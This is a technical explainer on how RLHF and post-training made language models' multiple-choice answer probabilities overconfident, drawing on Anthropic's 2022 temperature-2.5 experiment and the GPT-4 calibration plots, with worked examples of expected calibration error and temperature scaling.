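# Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that RLHF made language models overconfident

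## Calibration, answer probabilities and RLHF

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models they had trained with human feedback gave badly calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A single numerical adjustment, setting the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed the calibration. In March 2023, OpenAI published two calibration plots for GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.007 before post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's first training on text, and 0.074 after it.

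Many researchers now take it as settled that pretrained models are well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) starts from this premise, citing OpenAI's report. Researchers usually blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Judging the two findings requires some knowledge of how researchers measure calibration and what each stage of training rewards.

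### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any text, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A pretrained model, or base model, has been trained only to predict the next token.

To put a multiple-choice question to such a model, researchers write out the question, list the options under letters and end the prompt with the word "Answer:". They then read off the probabilities of the letter tokens, without needing the model to write anything. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of a question about who was the first president of the United States, with the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. If the model assigns 0.85 to the token B, its answer probability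 for Washington is 0.85. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence.

The answer letters matter because they give each option a single token. Without them, the probability of the right answer is split among phrasings such as "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration when a model had to write out the whole option. OpenAI's plots used questions from MMLU, a benchmark with four options per question. In its launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI described MMLU as 14,000 problems in 57 subjects.

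Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes, such as "70%" or "highly likely", when a user asks how sure it is. It can differ from the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model may put 0.98 on the token B and then write that it is 70% sure, because the "70%" is also generated text and nothing forces it to match the earlier probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of confidence in chat models. Both early findings are about answer probabilities, not stated confidence.

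When a company does not publish token probabilities, or a question is open-ended and has no answer letters whose probabilities can be read, researchers ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Tian and colleagues drew ten responses per question and took the most common answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew fifty, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of the largest group as the confidence.

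Chat models tend to open a response with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probabilities of the first token can be a poor guide to how accurate the answer will be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* therefore examines whether these models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow the chat format.

### Calibration plots and expected calibration error

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this test, and a calibration plot applies it at every level of confidence. To make the plot, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Each bin becomes one point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly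 calibrated, all points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal are bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for the older GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

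Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the number in all bins together. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Bin | Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
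|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.105. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. If the model had answered 24 of the 30 middle questions correctly instead of 18, accuracy in that bin would have been 0.80, ten points above confidence instead of ten points below, and the ECE would still have been 0.105. Both cases are miscalibration, but overconfidence means that confidence in the chosen answer is higher than its accuracy. Establishing overconfidence requires the plot or a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy.

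Nakkiran and colleagues did find underconfidence in base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. The most common answer among the fifty samples was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable, since the formula leaves several choices open. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Researchers can also count either only the top answer to each question or all of its options. Anthropic's charts use all options, as do OpenAI's plots, according to their caption. But Anthropic computed its ECE from top answers only, which Kadavath and colleagues note makes it larger. This is plausibly because each question has several options that get probabilities close to zero and are nearly always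 wrong, and including them lowers the average error.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues point out that a system which guesses at random between two options, and reports 50% every time, has a perfect ECE. A model that gave 0.99 to each right answer and 0.97 to each wrong one would separate them perfectly, but if it was often wrong, it would be badly overconfident. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with other statistics, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

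### Log loss in pretraining

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident prediction adds little to the loss when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong.

Suppose that, over many similar questions, the answer B is right 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability p. The average loss is

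−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

If a model assigns probability p to answers that are correct 60% of the time, its expected log loss is about 0.696 at p = 0.7, 0.673 at p = 0.6 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.6, the true frequency. A loss with this property is called a proper loss, and squared error is another example. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same kind of case, a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, to argue that pretraining should remove miscalibration, since lowering the probability slightly would reduce the loss.

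This is a tendency and no guarantee. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, observe that the true frequencies minimise a proper loss among all possible predictors, while actual training searches a restricted family of them. They give an example in which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, minimises log loss and still comes out severely miscalibrated. What matters in their account is whether some simple reshaping of the predictor's outputs could still lower the loss. For squared error they prove that

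(calibration error)² ≤ possible reduction in loss ≤ 2 × calibration error

where the calibration error is a smoothed relative of ECE. If no such reshaping would help much, the predictor is close to calibrated, and the reverse holds too. Large neural networks plausibly meet the condition because a few extra layers could carry out the reshaping, so training ought already to have found the gain. The authors present that last step as intuition and have no proof of it.

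A model's calibration can also differ between its training data and new data. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% in a 110-layer image classifier trained with log loss. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can lower the loss on them only by raising the network's confidence, and the extra confidence is unwarranted on new images. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that current models largely avoid this problem because their training sets are so large that lowering the loss on training data effectively also lowers it on new data.

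Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on open-ended questions, with models from four families. Base models that answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, were well calibrated in nearly all cases, and models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones.

### The stages of post-training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage procedure OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

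In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good responses to prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. The loss is generally still log loss on the next token, so the argument from the previous section still applies, but with the written demonstrations as the target.

The next stage produces a reward model. Contractors rank several of the language model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second network learns from the rankings to predict which output people would prefer. It returns a single score for a whole response. This stage does not change the language model.

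In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Log loss no longer drives the training. The reward does not require an answer that is right 60% of the time to have a probability of 0.6, and Tian and colleagues note that the objective favours moving probability to the most preferred answers.

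Developers usually restrain the process. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, the policy maximises

reward − β × KL(policy, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. With a high β the policy stays close to the original model and should keep more of its calibration, so the effect on calibration depends on the strength of the training as well as its kind.

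Nakkiran and colleagues make the same distinction. Their theory predicts calibration for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but makes no prediction for RLHF or for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They compared the base version of the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version further trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison is clean because each version was trained from the one before, but it covers only one small model and tests DPO rather than PPO.

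### Temperature

A temperature T is a number that divides a model's log-probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to one. If the original probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the new ones are

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T) + p₄^(1/T))

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution, and at very high T each of the four options approaches a probability of 0.25. Lowering T below 1 sharpens the distribution, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as T nears zero.

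Take a model that gives the four options A to D the probabilities 0.92, 0.059, 0.010 and 0.010, and set T to 2.5. Each probability is then raised to the power 1/2.5 = 0.4:

| Option | Original probability | Raised to the power 0.4 | Divided by the sum, 1.607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.967 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.059 | 0.322 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.10 |

The odds of A against B fall from about 16 to 1 to 3 to 1. A is still the first choice and B the second, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. If the model is right in 60% of the cases where it originally gave A a probability of 0.92, the new probability of 0.60 is calibrated.

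Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling to correct overconfident classifiers. They chose the temperature, T, by minimising log loss on held-out examples, without changing the network. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it worked better than more flexible methods on their image tasks.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, so it works best when a model's errors are all in the same direction. A model that is overconfident in law and underconfident in chemistry needs a T above 1 for law and below 1 for chemistry. Any single value other than 1 makes calibration worse in at least one subject, and a T of 1 changes nothing. Temperature can also change which of two questions the model is more confident about. At T = 2.5, an answer at 0.62 whose three alternatives split the remaining probability equally drops to 0.39, while an answer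 at 0.60 with one strong alternative at 0.39 drops only to 0.47.

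## Anthropic's 2022 experiment and the temperature of 2.5

The temperature of 2.5 comes from one paragraph and one figure in a July 2022 paper that is mostly about pretrained models. The idea behind it dates from April 2022, when Anthropic researchers reported that reinforcement learning had made their assistant models behave somewhat like ordinary language models run at a low temperature. They had found this in a test of gender bias rather than calibration.

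### Narrower outputs after RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained these assistants. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each step. They picked the more helpful response when asking for assistance, and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic trained its reward model, which it calls a preference model, on these choices.

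Anthropic skipped the supervised stage that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It started reinforcement learning from a context-distilled model, a pretrained model trained to respond as if a fixed prompt with sample conversations came before every input. Bai and colleagues liken this step to simple prompting. Comparing a context-distilled model with the finished assistant therefore comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning.

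Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF tends to lower the entropy of a model's outputs. They were using new versions of the assistant, roughly every week, to collect more comparisons, so lower entropy meant less varied data. They partly solved this by deploying several versions at once. They were also concerned that the results of a Python programming test would depend on the sampling temperature, so they tried five temperatures between 0 and 1 for the 52-billion-parameter models, with and without RLHF, and kept each model's best result.

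Bai and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers vote on each other's answers. RLHF made the log loss worse on both popular and unpopular answers, which they think is most likely due to the change of training objective. The gap in log-probability between the two grew, and they took this as a sign that the models had become better at distinguishing quality. But lowering a model's temperature could also widen this gap without improving its judgement.

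### Gender bias and the 1/T argument

Bai and colleagues first tried to measure gender bias by having the models finish sentences such as "The CEO was a". The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the other models to continue with a gendered word, so the measurements would have been mostly noise. They then reversed the order and had the models complete "For work, the lady is a" or "For work, the gentleman is a" with an occupation. They used 12 pairs of gendered terms and 76 occupations. The larger models, with or without RLHF, put about 2% to 8% of their probability on the listed occupations.

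For each occupation O, they computed a bias

B(O) = average over the 12 pairs of ln( P(O | female term) / P(O | male term) )

The overall score is the average absolute value of B(O) across the 76 occupations. It is zero if no occupation leans towards either gender.

The RLHF models had higher bias scores than the context-distilled models, with larger statistical errors. Bai and colleagues attribute both to lower entropy. Their "rough, heuristic explanation" is that a model with low-entropy outputs behaves somewhat like a plain language model at a temperature T below 1, and that the bias score and its error should both grow in proportion to 1/T.

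The 1/T follows from the definition of temperature. At temperature T, the log-probability of an occupation after a gendered term g becomes

ln q(O | g) = ln p(O | g) / T − ln Z(g)

where p is the original probability and Z(g) is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the male version from the female version gives

ln( q(O | female) / q(O | male) ) = (1/T) × ln( p(O | female) / p(O | male) ) − ln( Z(female) / Z(male) )

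If the two sums are about equal, the last term is close to zero and the bias is multiplied by 1/T. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.020 after "woman" and 0.005 after "man", a ratio of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the same model's ratio becomes 4 to the power 1/0.6, or about 10 to 1, and the logarithm of the ratio rises from 1.39 to 2.31.

Bai and colleagues checked the explanation by running the context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6, which gave bias scores very similar to those of the RLHF models. The biases for individual occupations were also very strongly correlated between the two kinds of model, as expected if RLHF had mainly amplified existing biases. Matching an average score is a fairly weak test, since a suitable temperature can probably match any moderate increase. The correlation across 76 occupations is better evidence, although it does not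 rule out smaller changes in individual occupations.

The bias of the RLHF models also appeared to grow with model size. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because they trained the larger models for longer. In their account, RLHF gradually lowers a model's "effective temperature", so the figure of 0.6 depends on how much training a model has had.

This test could not show whether the assistants were overconfident, because "For work, the lady is a" has no correct completion. The April paper did include a calibration study, but it covered the preference models, whose predictions of human choices became less well calibrated at high scores.

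### The pretrained models of July 2022

Kadavath and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on the April paper, wanted to know whether language models can judge their own answers. They started with multiple-choice questions because they thought a model with calibrated answer probabilities might also be able to give a calibrated probability that a proposed answer is true.

Anthropic's researchers used four pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These had the same architecture and training setup as the models in the April paper, but were trained on 850 billion tokens instead of 400 billion. About 10% of the training text was computer code. The researchers left out smaller models because these performed poorly on many of the tests.

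Kadavath and colleagues tested the models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection that many research groups contributed to. They also used MMLU, the reading-comprehension set QuALITY, the logical-reasoning set LogiQA, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. When the prompt included lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, and calibration improved with model size in almost all cases.

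Calibration also improved when the prompt contained solved examples, though it was typically good without them. In a zero-shot test the model sees only the question, and in a five-shot test it first sees five other questions with their answers. For BIG Bench, these examples came from the same task as the question, and for MMLU they came from any subject in the test set.

Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration. LogiQA was difficult for the models, but the large ones were still well calibrated on it. A model that does badly on a test can be well calibrated if its confidence in its answers is suitably low.

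Small changes to the questions could worsen these results. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and adding twenty examples to the prompt did not improve its performance.

A true-or-false version worked better. The researchers showed the model a question with one proposed answer, either the correct option or a randomly chosen wrong one, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". On BIG Bench, the largest pretrained model was very well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident even before any RLHF.

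When the model had written the proposed answer itself, the probability it assigned to "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), was poorly calibrated without examples and typically close to 50%. With twenty solved examples in the prompt, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated.

They also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. The training questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and the researchers labeled them by drawing thirty answers per question and counting how many were right. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task, where they were mostly too low. On Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the 52-billion-parameter model's estimates were so consistently low that they were of little use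 as probabilities. Adding Lambada, arithmetic and programming problems to the training set fixed this.

Anthropic's pretrained models were therefore best calibrated when the prompt listed concrete, lettered options. The claim that pretrained models are calibrated is much weaker for questions in other forms, even for these models.

### The RLHF policy at temperature 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues used human feedback to fine-tune the pretrained models they had been studying into helpful and harmless assistants, using the same procedure as in the April paper. They then plotted calibration curves for three evaluations, before and after changing the temperature.

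Without any adjustment, the policies appeared "very miscalibrated". Kadavath and colleagues did not find this surprising, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. They reported that setting the temperature to 2.5 for all three evaluations "largely fixes" the calibration. Their list of contributions describes the adjusted policies a little more cautiously, as "fairly well-calibrated on several evaluations". They don't name the three evaluations in the text or the caption, so neither shows whether MMLU, the benchmark OpenAI later used for GPT-4, was one of them.

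The passage refers to miscalibration rather than overconfidence, but the temperature change shows the direction of the error. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so it could bring the curves much closer to the diagonal only if confidence had been too high overall.

Anthropic's charts include the probabilities of all options, so overconfidence appears at both ends. If a test has four options per question and a policy puts nearly all of its probability on one of them, about a quarter of all the probabilities are close to 1 and three quarters are close to 0. With ten bins that each hold the same number of probabilities, two or three points lie near the right edge and the others crowd on the left. The points on the right fall below the diagonal because the favoured options are correct less often than their probabilities imply. The points on the left lie slightly above it because some of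 the options to which the policy gave almost no probability are correct.

A model can become overconfident because its confidence rises or because its accuracy falls. The April results make falling accuracy an unlikely explanation for the larger models. Bai and colleagues found that their 12- and 52-billion-parameter assistants did better than the corresponding pretrained models on MMLU and on most of the other standard tests they used, with TriviaQA the exception. Smaller models did lose accuracy after RLHF. The text does not give the size of the July policies, but if some were small, lower accuracy could have contributed to their miscalibration.

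Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so an improvement at T = 2.5 means that the policy's probabilities still contained much of the information needed for calibrated answers but were too extreme.

### Effective temperatures of 0.4 and 0.6

Kadavath and colleagues write that their result matches the earlier finding on gender bias. The two results agree in direction but differ in size. If reinforcement learning had changed the answer probabilities exactly as a temperature of 0.4 would, dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 would reverse the change, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The gender-bias test gave an effective temperature of 0.6, for which the correction would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

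The difference is considerable for individual answers. Take a pretrained model that gives four options the probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10:

| Option | Pretrained model | Sharpened to temperature 0.6 | Sharpened to temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If A is correct in 60% of such cases, the policy at 0.6 is overconfident by 19 points and the policy at 0.4 by 32 points.

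The two papers do not show which of several possible reasons explains the gap. The tasks were very different, since one involved the names of occupations in a sentence and the other involved answers to test questions. The pretrained models behind the July policies had been trained on more than twice as much text. The policies may also have had more reinforcement learning, which by Bai and colleagues' account would have lowered their effective temperature further.

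The two figures also have different reference points. Bai and colleagues compared the RLHF models with context-distilled models, although Kadavath and colleagues later described the comparison as one with "a basic language model". The temperature of 2.5 calibrates the policy's probabilities against the correct answers. It measures the sharpening caused by reinforcement learning only if the starting model was already calibrated on the same questions. If the pretrained model was slightly overconfident on them, part of the correction from 1 to 2.5 would offset that earlier overconfidence, and the effective temperature of the RLHF step would be somewhat higher than 0.4.

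The agreement between the two papers is best read as qualitative. In both, a model behaved after reinforcement learning as if someone had lowered its temperature, and a single number described most of the measured change. Neither number is a constant that developers could apply to another company's model.

### How far the experiment goes

Kadavath and colleagues call this "a quick experiment". They plot ECE for the pretrained models but give no ECE for the policy, before or after the adjustment. Their phrases "very miscalibrated" and "largely fixes" describe curves. Without the two ECE values, readers cannot tell how much error remained at T = 2.5 or compare the size of the effect with the rise from 0.007 to 0.074 that OpenAI reported.

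The Anthropic researchers also do not explain how they chose 2.5. Guo and colleagues had fitted their temperatures on held-out examples, separate from the questions they used to measure calibration. If the Anthropic researchers chose 2.5 using the same three evaluations they plotted, the improvement would look somewhat better than it would on new questions. The bias is probably small, because a single temperature shared by three evaluations cannot be tuned to each one. The most informative part of the result is that one value worked for all three. A separate temperature for every evaluation would have been much weaker evidence, since it would require labelled answers for each new kind of question.

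Some of the miscalibration could also come from an unfamiliar prompt format rather than from a general change in the model's confidence. Bai and colleagues had warned that rigidly formatted tests can be hard to apply to RLHF models, because every valid response may be unlike anything the model would normally produce. For example, the RLHF models avoided gendered words in sentences about a CEO. It is not clear whether the policies in the July experiment received the questions as plain text or as part of a conversation with an assistant, or how many solved examples came first.

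The experiment also covers only one company's training recipe, with one kind of preference data. But the policies came from the same pretrained models whose calibration the researchers had already measured in detail, so differences in architecture or pretraining data cannot explain their poor calibration after RLHF.

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that good calibration "can survive some forms of finetuning", but warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort it in ways that changing the temperature cannot repair.

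More training does not necessarily cause this kind of damage. If it only lowers the effective temperature further, a higher T will still undo it. Suppose a pretrained model has a confidence of 0.60 on one question and 0.95 on another, with the rest spread equally over three other options. Sharpening to a temperature of 0.4 raises these to about 0.935 and 0.9999. The two values still differ, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the originals. If training instead pushed both answers to 0.99, with the remainder again spread equally, every temperature would give them the same confidence, and the answer probabilities would no longer show which answer the pretrained model was more confident in. Less extreme cases, in which the distortion varies from one kind of prediction to another, need a more flexible correction. *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* proposes a method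 that predicts a separate temperature for each token.

Kadavath and colleagues are less hopeful in the limitations section, where they state that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose, such as RLHF policies, "will not be so well-calibrated", and that some of their methods may not work as well on them. They do not mention the temperature adjustment there. The two passages are compatible if the limitation refers to policies as they come out of training and the hope refers to policies after the temperature is adjusted. But the evidence for that hope comes only from multiple-choice answer probabilities. The paper does not test whether an RLHF policy can still judge its own written answers through P(True) or predict through P(IK) which questions it will get right, although these abilities were the main subject of the research.

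## OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training

Anthropic did not report a calibration error for its RLHF policies. In March 2023, eight months after Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI reported GPT-4's calibration error on the same questions before and after post-training. The comparison takes up one figure and two sentences of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI gave few details of how it ran the test and did not report trying to correct the calibration by changing the temperature.

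### The two panels

The figure has two calibration plots, each with a dotted diagonal showing perfect calibration. The left plot is for the model labeled "pre-train", which has an ECE of 0.007. The right plot is for the model labeled "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, which has an ECE of 0.074.

According to the caption, both panels use the same subset of MMLU, and the bins cover the model's confidence in each of the options A to D. Each question therefore contributes four predictions. Suppose GPT-4 gives B a probability of 0.90 and the other three options 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. B goes into a bin near the right edge and the other three go into a bin at the far left. If B is the right answer, it counts as correct in its bin, and the others count as incorrect in theirs.

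Both panels use the same questions, which is the main strength of the comparison, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain the change. The error rose by 0.067, or about tenfold. The tenfold figure sounds more dramatic mostly because the pretrained model's error was so close to zero.

Chance alone keeps ECE above zero when a test has a limited number of questions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.5, the share that are correct will typically differ from 0.5 by about four percentage points. An ECE of 0.007 therefore suggests that OpenAI used a fairly large number of questions, and with that many, a rise to 0.074 is too big to be noise.

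The left panel agrees with Anthropic's earlier results for its largest pretrained models on MMLU, so the claim that large pretrained models are calibrated on MMLU does not depend on GPT-4 alone. Kadavath and colleagues had tried various multiple-choice formats because of a brief, promising study of MMLU calibration by the developers of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model. The closest precedent for the right panel was Anthropic's quick experiment.

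### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI discusses the plots in the limitations section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It first warns that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong in its predictions" and may fail to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake. It then describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" but says that after post-training "the calibration is reduced". OpenAI words this more strongly in the caption, writing that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". It gives no statistical test or confidence interval, so "significantly" presumably means "by a lot".

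In its launch post, OpenAI repeats the passage almost word for word, but attributes the loss of calibration to "our current post-training process". The word "current" limits the finding to the method OpenAI was using in early 2023 and leaves open whether a different process would have preserved more of it.

Neither document describes the plotted result as overconfidence. The closest phrase, "confidently wrong", appears in a description of a general weakness of GPT-4 and seems to refer to how the model works through a task. A model could write out a wrong solution without checking it and still have calibrated answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

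OpenAI also does not mention RLHF or PPO in the caption or the sentences about calibration, only "post-training". Readers who attribute the loss of calibration to RLHF rely on the label "ppo" and on OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the report that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF.

### Reading overconfidence from the bars

The bars in the "ppo" panel show whether GPT-4's probabilities were too high or too low, which the ECE of 0.074 does not. They fall below the diagonal at high probabilities and rise above it at low ones.

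The bars to the right of 0.5 matter most for judging overconfidence. If a model gives an option a probability above 0.5, that option must be its first choice, because the probabilities of the other three add up to less than 0.5. Bars below the diagonal here therefore mean that the model's confidence in its first choices was higher than its accuracy. The bars to the left of 0.5 are harder to interpret, because an option at 0.4 could be the model's first choice on one question and its second choice on another.

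The bars that are too tall on the left are part of the same error. Each MMLU question has one correct option out of four, so 25% of the options are correct. If the four probabilities for each question add up to 100%, their average is also 25%, so probabilities that are too high in some bins must be balanced by probabilities that are too low in others. An underconfident model would show the reverse pattern, with bars above the diagonal on the right and below it on the left.

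### Top answers and all options

The size of the error is harder to interpret than its direction, because ECE depends on which predictions are counted. For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 four-option questions, always giving its first choice a probability of 0.95 and splitting the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three options. Its first choice is right 80% of the time, and when that choice is wrong, each of the other options is equally likely to be correct.

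| Predictions | Number | Confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Other options | 300 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.05 |

If only the top answers count, the ECE is 0.15. If all four options count, it is

(100/400) × 0.15 + (300/400) × 0.05 = 0.0375 + 0.0375 = 0.075

The second ECE is half the first, even though the model and its answers are the same. The result happens to be close to OpenAI's 0.074, but many other combinations of confidence and accuracy would give the same value, so the example is only an illustration and doesn't show how OpenAI's number arose.

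The all-option ECE also depends on the number of options. With ten options per question, the same 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy would give an all-option ECE of only 0.03, because nine tenths of the predictions would have very small errors.

Kadavath and colleagues included all options in their charts but only top answers in their ECE. They also reported a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight. They considered this measure better founded in theory, though less widely used. For the invented model, it would be about 0.087 over all options.

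OpenAI's caption describes the bins in the plot but does not specify which predictions went into the ECE. If the ECE is based only on the model's top answers, GPT-4's average confidence after post-training was at most 0.074 above its accuracy. If it is based on all answer options, the gap could have been about twice as large.

GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU gives some reason to doubt the all-option reading, or at least to think that the subset was unusual. OpenAI reports that the pretrained model scored 86.4%. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have a gap of 0.136 on its first choices and, by the same calculation as above, an all-option ECE of 0.068, slightly below 0.074. Reaching 0.074 would therefore probably require harder questions than MMLU as a whole, or a lower accuracy after post-training. Both are possible, and OpenAI does not report GPT-4's accuracy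 on the subset.

How the bins are formed can also change the result. If the invented model's 400 predictions go into ten bins of 40, as in Anthropic's method, the 100 first choices fill two bins and half of a third. Options with probabilities near zero fill the other half. Average confidence in this mixed bin is 0.483 and 43.3% of its predictions are correct, so the gap is only 0.05. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the all-option ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.070.

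The two panels can still be compared as long as OpenAI calculated both numbers the same way, which it presumably did.

### Missing details of the test

OpenAI does not say which MMLU questions it used or how many. If it drew the subset at random, the result should be close to the result for all of MMLU. But a model could be well calibrated in some subjects and poorly calibrated in others, so if OpenAI picked particular subjects, the result may apply only to those.

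The prompt for the calibration test is also unknown. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes two other MMLU tests with different prompts. For its main benchmark results, OpenAI put five solved examples before each question. For translated versions of MMLU, it used three examples and told the model that it was an intelligent agent. The calibration test may have used either of these prompts or another one.

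The prompt format could have affected the two models differently. OpenAI says in the launch post that the base model needs prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions". A list of solved questions ending in "Answer:" suits a pretrained model, which only has to continue the pattern, but it is less typical of the prompts a chat model receives after post-training. If OpenAI gave both models the same plain prompt, some of the "ppo" model's extra error could come from the unfamiliar format. If it rewrote the prompt as a conversation for the "ppo" model, the panels compare models with different prompts as well as different training.

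It is also unclear what OpenAI did with the probability that the model gave to tokens other than A, B, C and D. A pretrained model shown several solved examples will put almost all of its probability on the four letters, but a chat model might put much of it on the first word of a sentence. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one would hide this difference, while not rescaling them would lower the chat model's apparent confidence.

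The label "ppo" does not identify which version of GPT-4 was plotted. For the exams in the report, OpenAI used a version from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, one from 23 February for written answers, and one from December 2022 for a biology olympiad. The calibration plot could show any of these or an earlier one, so the plotted model may not be the one OpenAI released on the day it published the report.

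OpenAI declined to publish details of GPT-4's architecture, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. These reasons apply much less clearly to the number of test questions or the wording of a prompt.

### The steps between the two models

The two panels show GPT-4 at the start and end of post-training, and OpenAI made many changes in between. According to its launch post, OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour, drawing on tests by outside experts and on its experience with ChatGPT.

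OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human preferences, as it had done with InstructGPT, and added supervised fine-tuning data for areas it wanted to improve. During reinforcement learning, other copies of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify responses, for example by whether they were refusals in the desired style. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones, which had little to do with answering questions correctly. None of these rewards would directly encourage calibrated answer probabilities.

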